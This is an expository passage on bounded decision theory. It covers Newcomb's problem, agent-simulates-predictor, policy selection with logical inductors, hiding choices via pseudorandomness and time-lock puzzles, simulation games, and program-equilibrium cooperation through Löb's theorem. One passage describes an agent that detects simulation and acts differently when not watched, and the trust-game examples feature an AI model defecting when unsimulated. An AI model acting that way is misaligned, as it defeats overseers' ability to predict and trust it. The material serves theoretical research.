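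Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their inductor uses its resources inefficiently and that their results hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. So nobody can use the theory to calculate when an inductor will become good at predicting a given agent.

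### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) starts from a problem with trial and error. A learner that occasionally acts at random finds out what happens when its act is unexpected, but in Newcomb's problem it needs to know what happens when the act is expected. An agent that nearly always two-boxes, and one-boxes only occasionally at random, will find the opaque box empty when it one-boxes and conclude that one-boxing is a bad idea.

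He wanted the agent to experiment in a way that others could foresee but that its own estimates couldn't. His answer was to let an early state of the inductor do the choosing. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from December 2017, develops the idea. On day n the agent works as follows, where f(n) is much smaller than n:

1. Run the inductor for f(n) days.
2. Take a list of candidate policies. A policy is a program that reads the inductor's later probabilities and outputs an act.
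3. Use the early probabilities to estimate the payoff of adopting each policy, and adopt the one with the highest estimate. Now and then, adopt one at random instead, so that the estimates of neglected policies stay accurate.
4. Run the inductor up to day n, give its probabilities to the adopted policy, and do what the policy outputs.

For example, f(n) could be the number of digits in n. On day 1,000,000, the agent would then choose its policy using an inductor that had run for seven days, and carry it out using one that had run for a million days. The list of policies has to grow slowly, because otherwise most estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one whose estimate was too high.

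In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor runs the same inductor for more than f(n) days but far fewer than n. It fills the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent. The agent can compute the forecast exactly by day n, but not on day f(n). The predictor can repeat the first three steps, so it knows which policy the agent has adopted.

| Policy adopted early | Opaque box | Agent's average winnings |
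|---|---|---|
| Take one box, whatever the later probabilities are | full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes, whatever the later probabilities are | empty | $1,000 |
| Take whichever act looks best on day n | empty | $1,000 |
| Take one box with a probability just above 95 per cent | full | almost $1,000,050 |

The third policy is the usual way to lose in ASP, because by day n the agent knows the forecast. The early state can learn that the boxes tend to be empty under this policy, and it chooses one that one-boxes. Against a predictor with a 95 per cent cutoff, it can do slightly better by two-boxing just under one time in twenty. Demski also considers a predictor that puts in money in proportion to the probability it assigns to one-boxing. Against that predictor the best policy is to one-box every time, since each percentage point of lower probability costs the agent $10,000 and gains it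 at most $10.

The early choice doesn't stop the agent from using later knowledge in other problems. If it will have to bet on a digit of pi that it can't calculate early on, it can adopt a policy of betting according to its later probabilities. One reader suggested committing to ignore certain information. Demski replied that information doesn't divide neatly into what to ignore and what to use, and that the agent should ask how it wants to respond to each piece.

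LaVictoire found that how well proof-searching agents do in ASP depends on which side has the stronger axioms. This matters much less for logical inductors, because an inductor with enough computing time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why a proof searcher can't easily do the same. Suppose the searcher wants to prove that it should stop now and one-box, because the predictor could no longer prove what it does if it thought for longer. The searcher must stop early enough to prove that the predictor can follow it, but late enough to have checked that the predictor reaches no false results. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions. An inductor probably does have a suitable period for stopping, since it can come to rely on the predictor without verifying everything the predictor does.

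### How early is early enough?

Demski called his method a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone chooses f(n) well, and it doesn't explain how to do that. If f(n) is too large, the agent already knows the forecast when it picks its policy, and if f(n) is too small, the early probabilities are close to nonsense. The guarantees are about what happens as n grows, so they take longer to become useful when f(n) grows slowly. If f(n) is the number of digits in n, for example, the agent can't use the inductor's day-100 probabilities until day 10^99.

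Sometimes no choice of f(n) is early enough. Demski imagines a creator who reads an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. This is ASP, except that the reward is existence instead of the million dollars, so before the agent knows that it exists, it should adopt the policy of planting flowers. But if its starting axioms describe the agent, or its first data come from its own senses, it knows from the beginning that it exists.

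In Troll Bridge, another of Demski's problems, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. Demski sketches a proof, which he hadn't checked in detail, that the agent eventually crosses only when experimenting, even if it began with sensible beliefs. The argument applies to any f(n) that keeps growing, so making f grow more slowly only delays the failure.

A reader proposed adding stages, so that a very early state decides how to use a fairly early one, and so on. A later commenter replied that this does not remove the trade-off, because the agent still has too little information if it chooses too early and too much if it chooses too late. A general solution would therefore require knowing in advance which information the agent should respond to, which would be possible only by luck or by thinking for a long time, and thinking for a long time defeats the purpose.

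Demski was more doubtful in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). The early state can always adopt the policy of thinking longer before committing itself, so bad early beliefs would do little harm if the early state recognised how bad they were. But logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at short times, so the early state may not recognise this. Demski also objected that two agents who both try to commit first end up in a "race to make the most uninformed decision". He suggested that an agent might instead learn from experience when to act as though it had decided early.

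Martín Soto criticises early commitment more broadly in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He grants that early commitment is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible according to its starting beliefs. But those beliefs may lead the agent to commit to ignoring the evidence that would have corrected them. He thinks such agents would probably do worse on average in complicated environments, and would more often fail to coordinate. This objection to early commitment as a general habit is weaker in ASP, where the early state has to get only one simple fact right.

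### Can a weak predictor be right the first time?

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed in an online exchange about whether ASP makes sense as a single choice. Kosoy approaches decision problems through learning theory and prefers to start from repeated play. Suppose a crude predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its previous choice. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box in the next round. One-boxing is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. An agent that values the future less than that should take both boxes, and Kosoy sees nothing wrong with that, because the agent is getting what it prefers.

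Demski thought this overlooked the benefit of being a one-boxer in the first round. If the predictor can read the agent's source code and both have time to think before that round, the predictor may well foresee one-boxing and fill the box. Even an agent that cares only about the first round would then do better as a one-boxer. Demski also pointed out that future rounds give no reason to one-box in the last Newcomb problem an agent expects to face. If even a weak predictor can foresee two-boxing there, one-boxing in the previous round can't improve the final prediction, and the same reasoning tends to remove the incentive to one-box in earlier rounds.

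Kosoy replied that an agent much stronger than the predictor could defy the forecast, and would need some way of knowing that the predictor was reliable. The agent might know this from having met many such predictors in turn, but then it would already have learned that the box is full when it one-boxes, which makes this another case of repeated play.

Demski replied to the first point that the agent could defy the forecast but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect defiance. That seems right, since the proof about the diagonal agent doesn't show that a weak predictor must be wrong about an agent that only wants money.

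On the second point, he suggested that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems drawn at random, trying only to do well in each one. It could learn that it sometimes does better by settling a choice early in deliberation, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning, and continuing to refine its probabilities afterwards. It might learn this too late, and its best option would then probably be to take both boxes.

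Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a learner that might do something similar over repeated rounds. The learner chooses which programs to run on an attached computer. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the learner's complete internal state, including any random bits, and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the learner runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor can perform. In that case, the predictor might, for example, assume that the learner will two-box.

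The learner doesn't need a full model of this predictor, because it can learn the partial rule "if I run no expensive programs and take one box, the box will be full". That rule guarantees $1,000,000, the most the learner can get if nobody can exploit the predictor, so Kosoy expects the learner to settle on one-boxing. Learning exactly how its internal state determines the forecast would alone guarantee only the $1,000, because that knowledge doesn't fix what the state will be.

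Kosoy's predictor is weaker than the learner in the same way as Slepnev's, which gave up after N steps and assumed two-boxing. Her learner finds out by experience that the box is empty when it uses too much computation to decide. Demski's agent would have to learn this from practice problems before its first real round, and it isn't clear how closely those problems would have to resemble the real one.

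### What learners do when the predictor can read them

Published work on learners in Newcomb's problem mostly leaves the predictor's computing power out. It still shows which kinds of learning lead to one-boxing.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that keep an estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p. The average rewards are then:

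one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 10p + 5

the learner's overall average: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The average is highest at p = 1, where the learner gets 10. But for any fixed p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every act the policy uses must be the best act given that policy. Only constant two-boxing meets this condition, so the learner ends up with 5. A learner that stops experimenting can remain a one-boxer, because it never finds out that two-boxing would have earned more.

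The cause is the one Demski identified. The predictor knows p but not which act the learner will draw, so it can't foresee when the learner will experiment with two-boxing. If the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, this becomes an ordinary learning problem. Bell and colleagues put no limit on the predictor's computing power, but they mention that a predictor unable to extract the exact probabilities from the source code could estimate them by running the agent repeatedly.

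*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a learner that learns to one-box. In each round, it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. In the long run, the learner's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner estimates, the learner must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further short of the total promised.

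The learner can do this by holding an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its savings, and the highest bidder makes the choice. It pays its bid and keeps whatever reward follows, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances let hypotheses with little money bid again from time to time.

If the box is full whenever the learner one-boxes, the hypothesis "take one box and expect the million" is correct every time the learner tests it, so the learner can reject it only finitely many times. The learner's estimates must therefore eventually be at least a million, and since they can't be too high on average, it must actually earn that much. Bell's learners fail because they effectively consider what two-boxing would have paid in a round where they one-boxed, which this learner never does.

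The theory's limits on computing power apply to the learner and its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a learner that can test every hypothesis within a given order of running time must exceed that limit, though only slightly. A predictor confined to the same limit therefore couldn't run the learner, and the theorem doesn't show that the predictor's forecasts would be right.

Suppose a crude predictor forecasts that the learner will repeat its previous choice, and the learner can see what that choice was. One hypothesis recommends two-boxing in every round and promises $1,001,000 after a round of one-boxing and $1,000 after a round of two-boxing. Two-boxing always yields the promised amount, so under Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion the learner's average reward must be at least as high as the average promise. But whenever the learner one-boxes, it gets $1,000 less than the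 promise, so it can one-box in only a vanishing fraction of rounds, and its average winnings fall to $1,000. The criterion concerns only the reward in the current round, while Kosoy's argument for one-boxing against such a predictor depends on caring about the next round.

The most recent experiments use infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy helped develop. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions without assigning each one a probability, and it chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version of such an agent for simple one-step problems.

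Their Newcomb test has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing. With accuracy α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so a perfect predictor matches p and a useless one tosses a coin. The agent's expected reward works out as

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The expected payoff rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it. The standard formula gives the same threshold when the large prize is ten times the small one. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

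The test confirms that the program calculates correctly, but the agent learned nothing, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule for filling the box. It didn't need its worst-case reasoning either, since nothing about the set-up was unknown. It earned more than an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would have. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends one-boxing here, though they think it does so for the wrong reason.

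Another of their tests did involve learning, but no predictor. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that gave a reward more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior put the share at only 1 per cent typically fell about 610 short of the best possible total, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, the Bayesian agent fell 0.4 short and the infra-Bayesian agent about 40.

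The predictor in the Newcomb test reads p directly, no matter how the agent arrives at it, and the agent isn't penalized for long calculations. The experiments therefore don't test Kosoy's suggestion that a powerful agent could learn to avoid thoughts that its predictor lacks the computing power to follow.

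## Can an agent hide its choice from a predictor?

The predictor in the infra-Bayesian test could read the agent's probability of one-boxing, but not which act the agent would then draw. If the draw is truly random and comes after the predictor has filled the box, no amount of computing power lets the predictor foresee it. Aaronson argues that quantum mechanics supplies such draws. Measurements on pairs of separated particles are correlated in ways that results fixed in advance could not produce, unless the particles signal faster than light or some hidden coordination links the distant instruments. Cryptographers can use these correlations to certify random bits. If the bits pass certain statistical tests, they must be close to random unless such coordination exists.

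As in matching pennies, a fair toss of this kind limits every predictor to 50 per cent accuracy. But a predictor can still work out the probability p that the agent will one-box. When a reader suggested that quantum randomness would defeat the predictor, Aaronson replied that the predictor needs only these probabilities. The agent's winnings then depend on what the predictor does with p.

### Three rules for filling the box

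Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for any agent that randomises. Such an agent gets $1,000 if its draw tells it to take both boxes, and nothing otherwise.

Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, supposes instead that the predictor fills the box with probability p. Its draw and the agent's are independent, so the box is full and the agent one-boxes with probability p², and so on for the other combinations. Taking only an empty box pays nothing, so the expected winnings are

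p² × 1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × 1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The best policy is to one-box every time, as it is with Demski's predictor, which puts in money in proportion to p. Aaronson concludes that randomness does not change the paradox. Neal notes that under this rule evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends p = 1 and causal decision theory (CDT) recommends p = 0, although the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half.

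A predictor could also use a majority rule, filling the box whenever p is above one half. The agent's expected winnings are then 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) if p is above one half, and 1,000(1 − p) otherwise.

| Probability of one-boxing | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500,500 | $500 |
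| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Randomising increases the agent's expected winnings only under the majority rule. An agent with p = 0.51 always finds the box full and also collects the other $1,000 in 49 per cent of cases. Its average winnings approach $1,000,500 as p falls towards one half. The early-deciding agent in Demski's version of "agent simulates predictor" used the same strategy against a cutoff of 95 per cent.

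But the agent has to follow its coin. Once it has settled on 0.51, it can infer that the box is full, and if the coin then comes up "one box", it would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes instead. Neal makes a similar point with a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right 80 per cent of the time. But someone who has decided on 0.8 knows that the forecast is "one box", and so should take both boxes, even under EDT. An agent that would act on this reasoning really has a one-boxing probability of 0, and a predictor that detects this leaves the box empty.

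Neal finds Nozick's rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. He also thinks participants seldom have a reason to randomise, although doing so can help against a predictor that runs several unreliable simulations of the same person.

### Looking random without a coin

Can an agent without a source of true randomness do as well? In a story by Leslie (1991), the narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing "as randomly as I could", and has always found a message from a Professor Laplace, who foresaw the choice. In Aaronson's key-pressing experiment, Aaronson couldn't beat his own program even though he knew how it worked. One student, who said he "just used his free will", held the program to exactly 50 per cent accuracy.

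Neal suggests taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. The result seems random to you, but a predictor that simulates your thoughts can do the same sum, just as it can count the letters in the summer camp's name.

A better option is a pseudorandom generator, a program from cryptography that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that no program with a limited budget can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Let a test be a program that reads a string and outputs yes or no. The generator is secure against a budget of t steps, with error ε, if every test within that budget has probabilities of outputting yes on a generated string and on a truly random one that differ by at most ε.

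This also makes the next bit hard to predict. Suppose a program could read the first hundred bits of the output and predict the next one with 60 per cent accuracy. We could use it to build a test that outputs yes when the prediction is right. The test would output yes with probability 0.5 on truly random strings and 0.6 on generated ones, a difference of 0.1. So if the generator is secure with ε much smaller than 0.1, no such program can run within the computing budget.

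After the predictor has read its code, an agent can toss coins to get a 128-bit seed, feed the seed to a pseudorandom generator, and use successive bits of the output to make its choices. In matching pennies between automata, the agent had to store every random move it would play. With a generator, a secret 128-bit seed is enough for millions of rounds, provided that the predictor's computing time is limited. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible seeds, so a predictor that tried 10^18 a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. For a single choice of boxes, one secret coin toss is enough, and the agent doesn't need the generator.

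The agent's choice stays hidden only if the seed stays secret. If the programmer wrote the seed into the source code, a predictor with the code can run the generator and work out the choice in little more time than the agent takes. Knowing the generator's code without the seed doesn't help the predictor, because the definition of a pseudorandom generator already lets the tests use that code.

### Time-lock puzzles

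An agent whose predictor has its entire code, with no secret seed, can still hide its choice if it has more time than the predictor. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a suitable calculation in 1996, which they called a time-lock puzzle. The agent's code contains a starting number a, a number of rounds T, and a modulus N, which is the product of two large secret primes u and v. The agent then works as follows:

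1. Square a, divide by N and keep the remainder.
2. Square that remainder, divide by N and again keep the remainder. Continue until it has done T squarings.
3. Take one box if the final number is odd, and both boxes if it is even.

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a predictor can't save time by splitting the work among many machines. Nobody knows a substantially faster method that uses only a, T and N.

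Anyone who knows u and v can use a shortcut. The final number is the remainder of a^(2^T) after division by N. Euler's theorem lets them replace the exponent 2^T with its remainder after division by (u − 1)(v − 1), as long as a shares no factor with N. Take u = 7, v = 11, a = 2 and T = 10. Then N is 77, (u − 1)(v − 1) is 60, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. So the final number is 2^4 = 16, and the agent takes both boxes. Squaring step by step gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. With a 2,048-bit N and a trillion rounds, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a trillion.

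The diagonal agent makes a weaker predictor wrong every time and requires no unproved assumption, but the programmer has to design it for that specific predictor. A time-lock agent works against every predictor that doesn't know the factors and has too little time for T squarings, though it only reduces the predictor to guessing.

Nobody has proved that either pseudorandom generators or time-lock puzzles are secure. Both would fail if P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A predictor could then recover the seed from a long enough record of choices, or factor N. Most computer scientists think P and NP differ, but proving it wouldn't be enough, because the proof might show only that some rare cases are hard, and hiding a choice requires typical cases to be hard. Hiding a choice with a time-lock puzzle also requires that there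 is no shortcut besides factoring N, and that a predictor without time to solve the puzzle can't guess whether the answer is odd or even. A large quantum computer could also factor N efficiently, so this method may eventually stop working.

### When is it worth hiding?

An agent gains very little by hiding its choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor can't tell what a time-lock agent will do and gives each choice a 50% chance. If the predictor treats this like randomising and follows Nozick's rule, it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets at most $1,000. If it follows Aaronson's rule instead, it fills the box half the time, and the agent's expected payoff is $500,500. An agent that openly one-boxes earns far more in either case.

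Under the majority rule, an agent with even odds also finds an empty box. It could use the digits of its final number to imitate a coin weighted 51 to 49 towards one-boxing, and the predictor would then fill the box. A programmer who knows the factors could pick a starting number that leads to two-boxing. The predictor would still see odds of 51 to 49, and the agent would collect $1,001,000. But a predictor that suspected she knew the factors would have good reason to expect two-boxing.

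Hiding is much more valuable in matching pennies, where a predictable agent loses a point every round and an agent with a hidden fair coin breaks even.

### If the predictor has to pay

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and has no interests of its own. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study a predictor that has interests and can choose whether to predict. They take any two-player game and give one player an extra option. That player can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn the other's exact move, even if the other picks it at random, and then make the best reply.

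In the main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to Bobble, a company whose AI assistant would manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble gains $150,000 and Alice loses her $100,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything. If Alice trusts Bobble, it gains more by defecting, so without simulation she walks out.

Now let Alice pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, without Bobble knowing whether she has. If Bobble always cooperated, she would save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then want to defect. So an equilibrium with simulation, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, requires both to randomise:

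- Suppose Bobble defects with probability d. Simulating saves Alice an average of $100,000 × d compared with trusting blindly, and it costs $7,000. She is willing to do either if d is 0.07.
- Suppose Alice trusts blindly with probability t and simulates otherwise. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and an average of $150,000 × t by defecting, so it is willing to do either if t is 1/6.

Alice expects 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 and Bobble expects $25,000. If the cost of simulating falls to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1 per cent of the time and Alice expects $23,750, but she still simulates five times in six. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly, a small change in cost alters the simulated player's strategy but not how often the simulator simulates.

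They also prove that if simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of trust games, apart from some with tied payoffs. In these games, both players would gain if the simulated player could bind itself to a move in advance. The old equilibria may survive too, so simulation doesn't guarantee trust. For example, Alice can still walk out without simulating if she expects Bobble to defect.

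In other games, being easy to simulate harms a player. It can never help in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, if each simulation takes 0.1 points off the predictor's score, the predictor simulates every round and gains 0.9 points each time, while the agent loses a full point however it randomises.

Simulation can even hurt the simulator. In one game, the simulator chooses a row and the other player a column, with the simulator's payoff first:

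| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always prefers Left, so the row player answers Down and gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player picks Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer Up. The row player then gets only 1. In the same way, the human who demanded nine dollars out of ten took advantage of her opponent's ability to simulate her.

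Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two people can earn 100 each from a joint business, after which one of them locks away the profits with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends the thief to jail, so the money is safe without simulation. If the other partner can easily simulate the one with the password, they could learn it and steal the money, so the one with the password refuses to start the business and neither earns anything.

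All this assumes that the simulated program is the one that will actually play, and that it can't tell whether it is being simulated. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that could recognise the predictor's simulation would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in the real game, and so win $1,001,000.

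### If simulation reveals only the odds

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies players whose random draws nobody can predict. Simulating a rock-paper-scissors program then shows only that it plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help the opponent. In matching pennies, the agent again breaks even, and the predictor has no reason to simulate it.

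The same secrecy can destroy trust. In their version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. Cooperation earns each of them $20,000, while defection moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. If the robot cooperates with probability q, she gains an average of 20,000q − 100,000(1 − q) dollars by trusting it, which is positive when q is above 5/6. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot above that level, so Bob has no reason to send a more reliable one. But trusting a robot at that level earns her nothing on average, so she can't recover the $2,000 and walks out without simulating. Bob lowers his robot's reliability for the same reason that an agent facing the majority rule lowers p towards one half, but Alice can refuse to play, while a predictor with a fixed rule keeps filling the box.

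More generally, simulation that reveals only the odds can't make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before replying. It can help if Alice can trust Bob partially and his robot can't tell how much she trusts it. Suppose partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and moves $25,000 from Alice to Bob if it defects. She then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 15 times in 17 (about 88 per cent). Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot cooperating that often, which is enough for Alice to profit.

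In equilibrium, Bob sends the 88 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and then either trusts fully or walks out. The rest of the time, she trusts partially without simulating. On average she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Kovařík and colleagues also find that this weaker form of simulation can help when players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. They show that deciding whether it helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard.

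Exact prediction is usually an advantage, but adding a password to the partial-trust game makes it a disadvantage. Bob would refuse to deal with Alice if she could foresee the exact password. If she can learn from simulation only that he'll choose it at random, his profits stay safe, and she can still check how reliable his robot is before trusting it.

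## Can two bounded agents predict each other?

In the games with Alice and Bob, only one side could simulate the other. The standard case in which both can is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that read each other's source code before they move. Each program is then both an agent and a predictor. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

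| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other program does, just as two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the box. But each program can make its move depend on the other's code. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

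The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Several researchers have found it independently since 1984. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. It needs almost no computing power because it only compares two texts.

It is also very fragile. In an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space is enough to break the agreement. The agreement also breaks if one program is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if they match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Filan once entered a tournament for short programs with a time limit, in which many entrants only searched the opponent's code for a string that seemed to indicate cooperation. Oesterheld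 recalls that the winning program in an earlier tournament contained such a string but defected.

Causal decision theory (CDT) can recommend submitting a program that cooperates, because the other program will read the code and respond to it. CDT would not recommend cooperating to a program that is already running, because the other program already has its code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that such a program benefits from its decision because the other program reads its code, which happens before it outputs that decision. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets the million in the same way, through a prediction made before the choice.

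### The regress

Suppose each program tries to predict the other by running it and then copies its move. Program A runs B, which runs A, which runs B, and so on, so neither program ever reaches an answer.

Lewis and Richardson showed that a contrary agent and its predictor can't both finish their computations, because the agent would act against a correct forecast. That contradiction doesn't arise when two programs simulate each other and each copies the other's choice. It is consistent for both to cooperate and also for both to defect, but the simulations never determine which they do.

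A step limit ends the regress, but then the programs need a default move. Suppose both defect when they run out of steps. At least one will run out, and the other will either run out too or finish its simulation and copy the defection, so each gets 1. If the default is to cooperate, the same reasoning gives each 3. But an opponent can then idle until the program runs out of steps, defect, and get 4.

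### Waiting for a proof

A program can instead try to prove that the other will cooperate. The idea goes back to unpublished work by Slepnev, who also posed the limited predictor problem. Critch's version, FairBot, searches for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound, because there is then no proof that a defector cooperates.

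Two FairBots both cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch writes that he and everyone he asked, dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, got this wrong at first. Each one's search seems to depend on the other's, so it looks as if both searches will fail and both FairBots will defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem. For any statement P, if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P.

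If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable in PA, then it is true", it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The condition is therefore demanding, even though anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a standard construction to produce a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then P". PA can also check the proof of S, so it proves that S is provable. Therefore it proves P.
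2. PA can carry out that argument itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption, PA proves "if P is provable, then P". Combining the two gives "if S is provable, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S. It can check this proof as well, and so it proves P.

Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. PA can prove this from their code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem then gives P, and neither program has to trace the other's search.

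This argument leaves out the limit on proof length. Barasz and colleagues (2014) developed it for idealised agents that can always tell whether a statement has a proof, however long, which no computer program can do. Critch extended it to agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

### Critch's version for limited proofs

Critch replaces the single statement P with a family of statements p(k), one for each number k, and limits the length of proofs to f(k) characters. His theorem has two conditions:

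- PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof within f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.
- f is computable and grows fast enough.

If both hold, there is a threshold K such that PA proves p(k) for every k above K.

How fast f(k) must grow depends on the length of the proof. The proof has to include k, which takes about log k characters in binary. It also has to check other proofs, as in the first and last steps above, and those checks count toward the length limit. Let E(n) be the number of characters needed to prove in PA that a given proof of n characters exists. Then f(k) must grow faster than E(c × log k) for every constant c. If E(n) grows no faster than some fixed power of n, then f(k) = k is easily enough for large k.

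For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate, and f(k) is k. The first condition follows from FairBot's code, so two FairBots cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. If k is too small for either to complete a proof, both defect.

The limits don't have to be equal. Critch calls a program fair if finding a proof that its opponent cooperates is enough to make it cooperate. The search limit is k plus an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a program has to describe the program. If this allowance grows fast enough, any two fair programs cooperate with each other once both limits are large enough.

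If one FairBot's limit is too small, it defects. There is then no proof of cooperation for a stronger FairBot to find, so it defects too and each gets 1. Increasing the stronger program's limit doesn't help, but it does no harm either, unlike in "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), where the agent loses the million by computing the forecast. If a strong FairBot traces a weaker FairBot's entire search and finds that it cooperates, that is another proof of cooperation, so the strong one cooperates too.

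Critch's theorem limits the length of proofs but not the time it takes to find them, which is its main weakness as a theorem about bounded agents. As in the limited predictor problem, trying every possible proof would take far too long, so a practical FairBot would need a much faster way to find them.

Two programs can also cooperate without relying on Löb's theorem. In one method from *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb*, program A cooperates if and only if it can prove "if A cooperates, then B cooperates", and B cooperates if it can prove that A does. Since A cooperates only after finding a proof, B can verify that A cooperated, so the statement A needs is provable. The drawback is that A has to know that if it cooperates, it will be for a reason B can follow.

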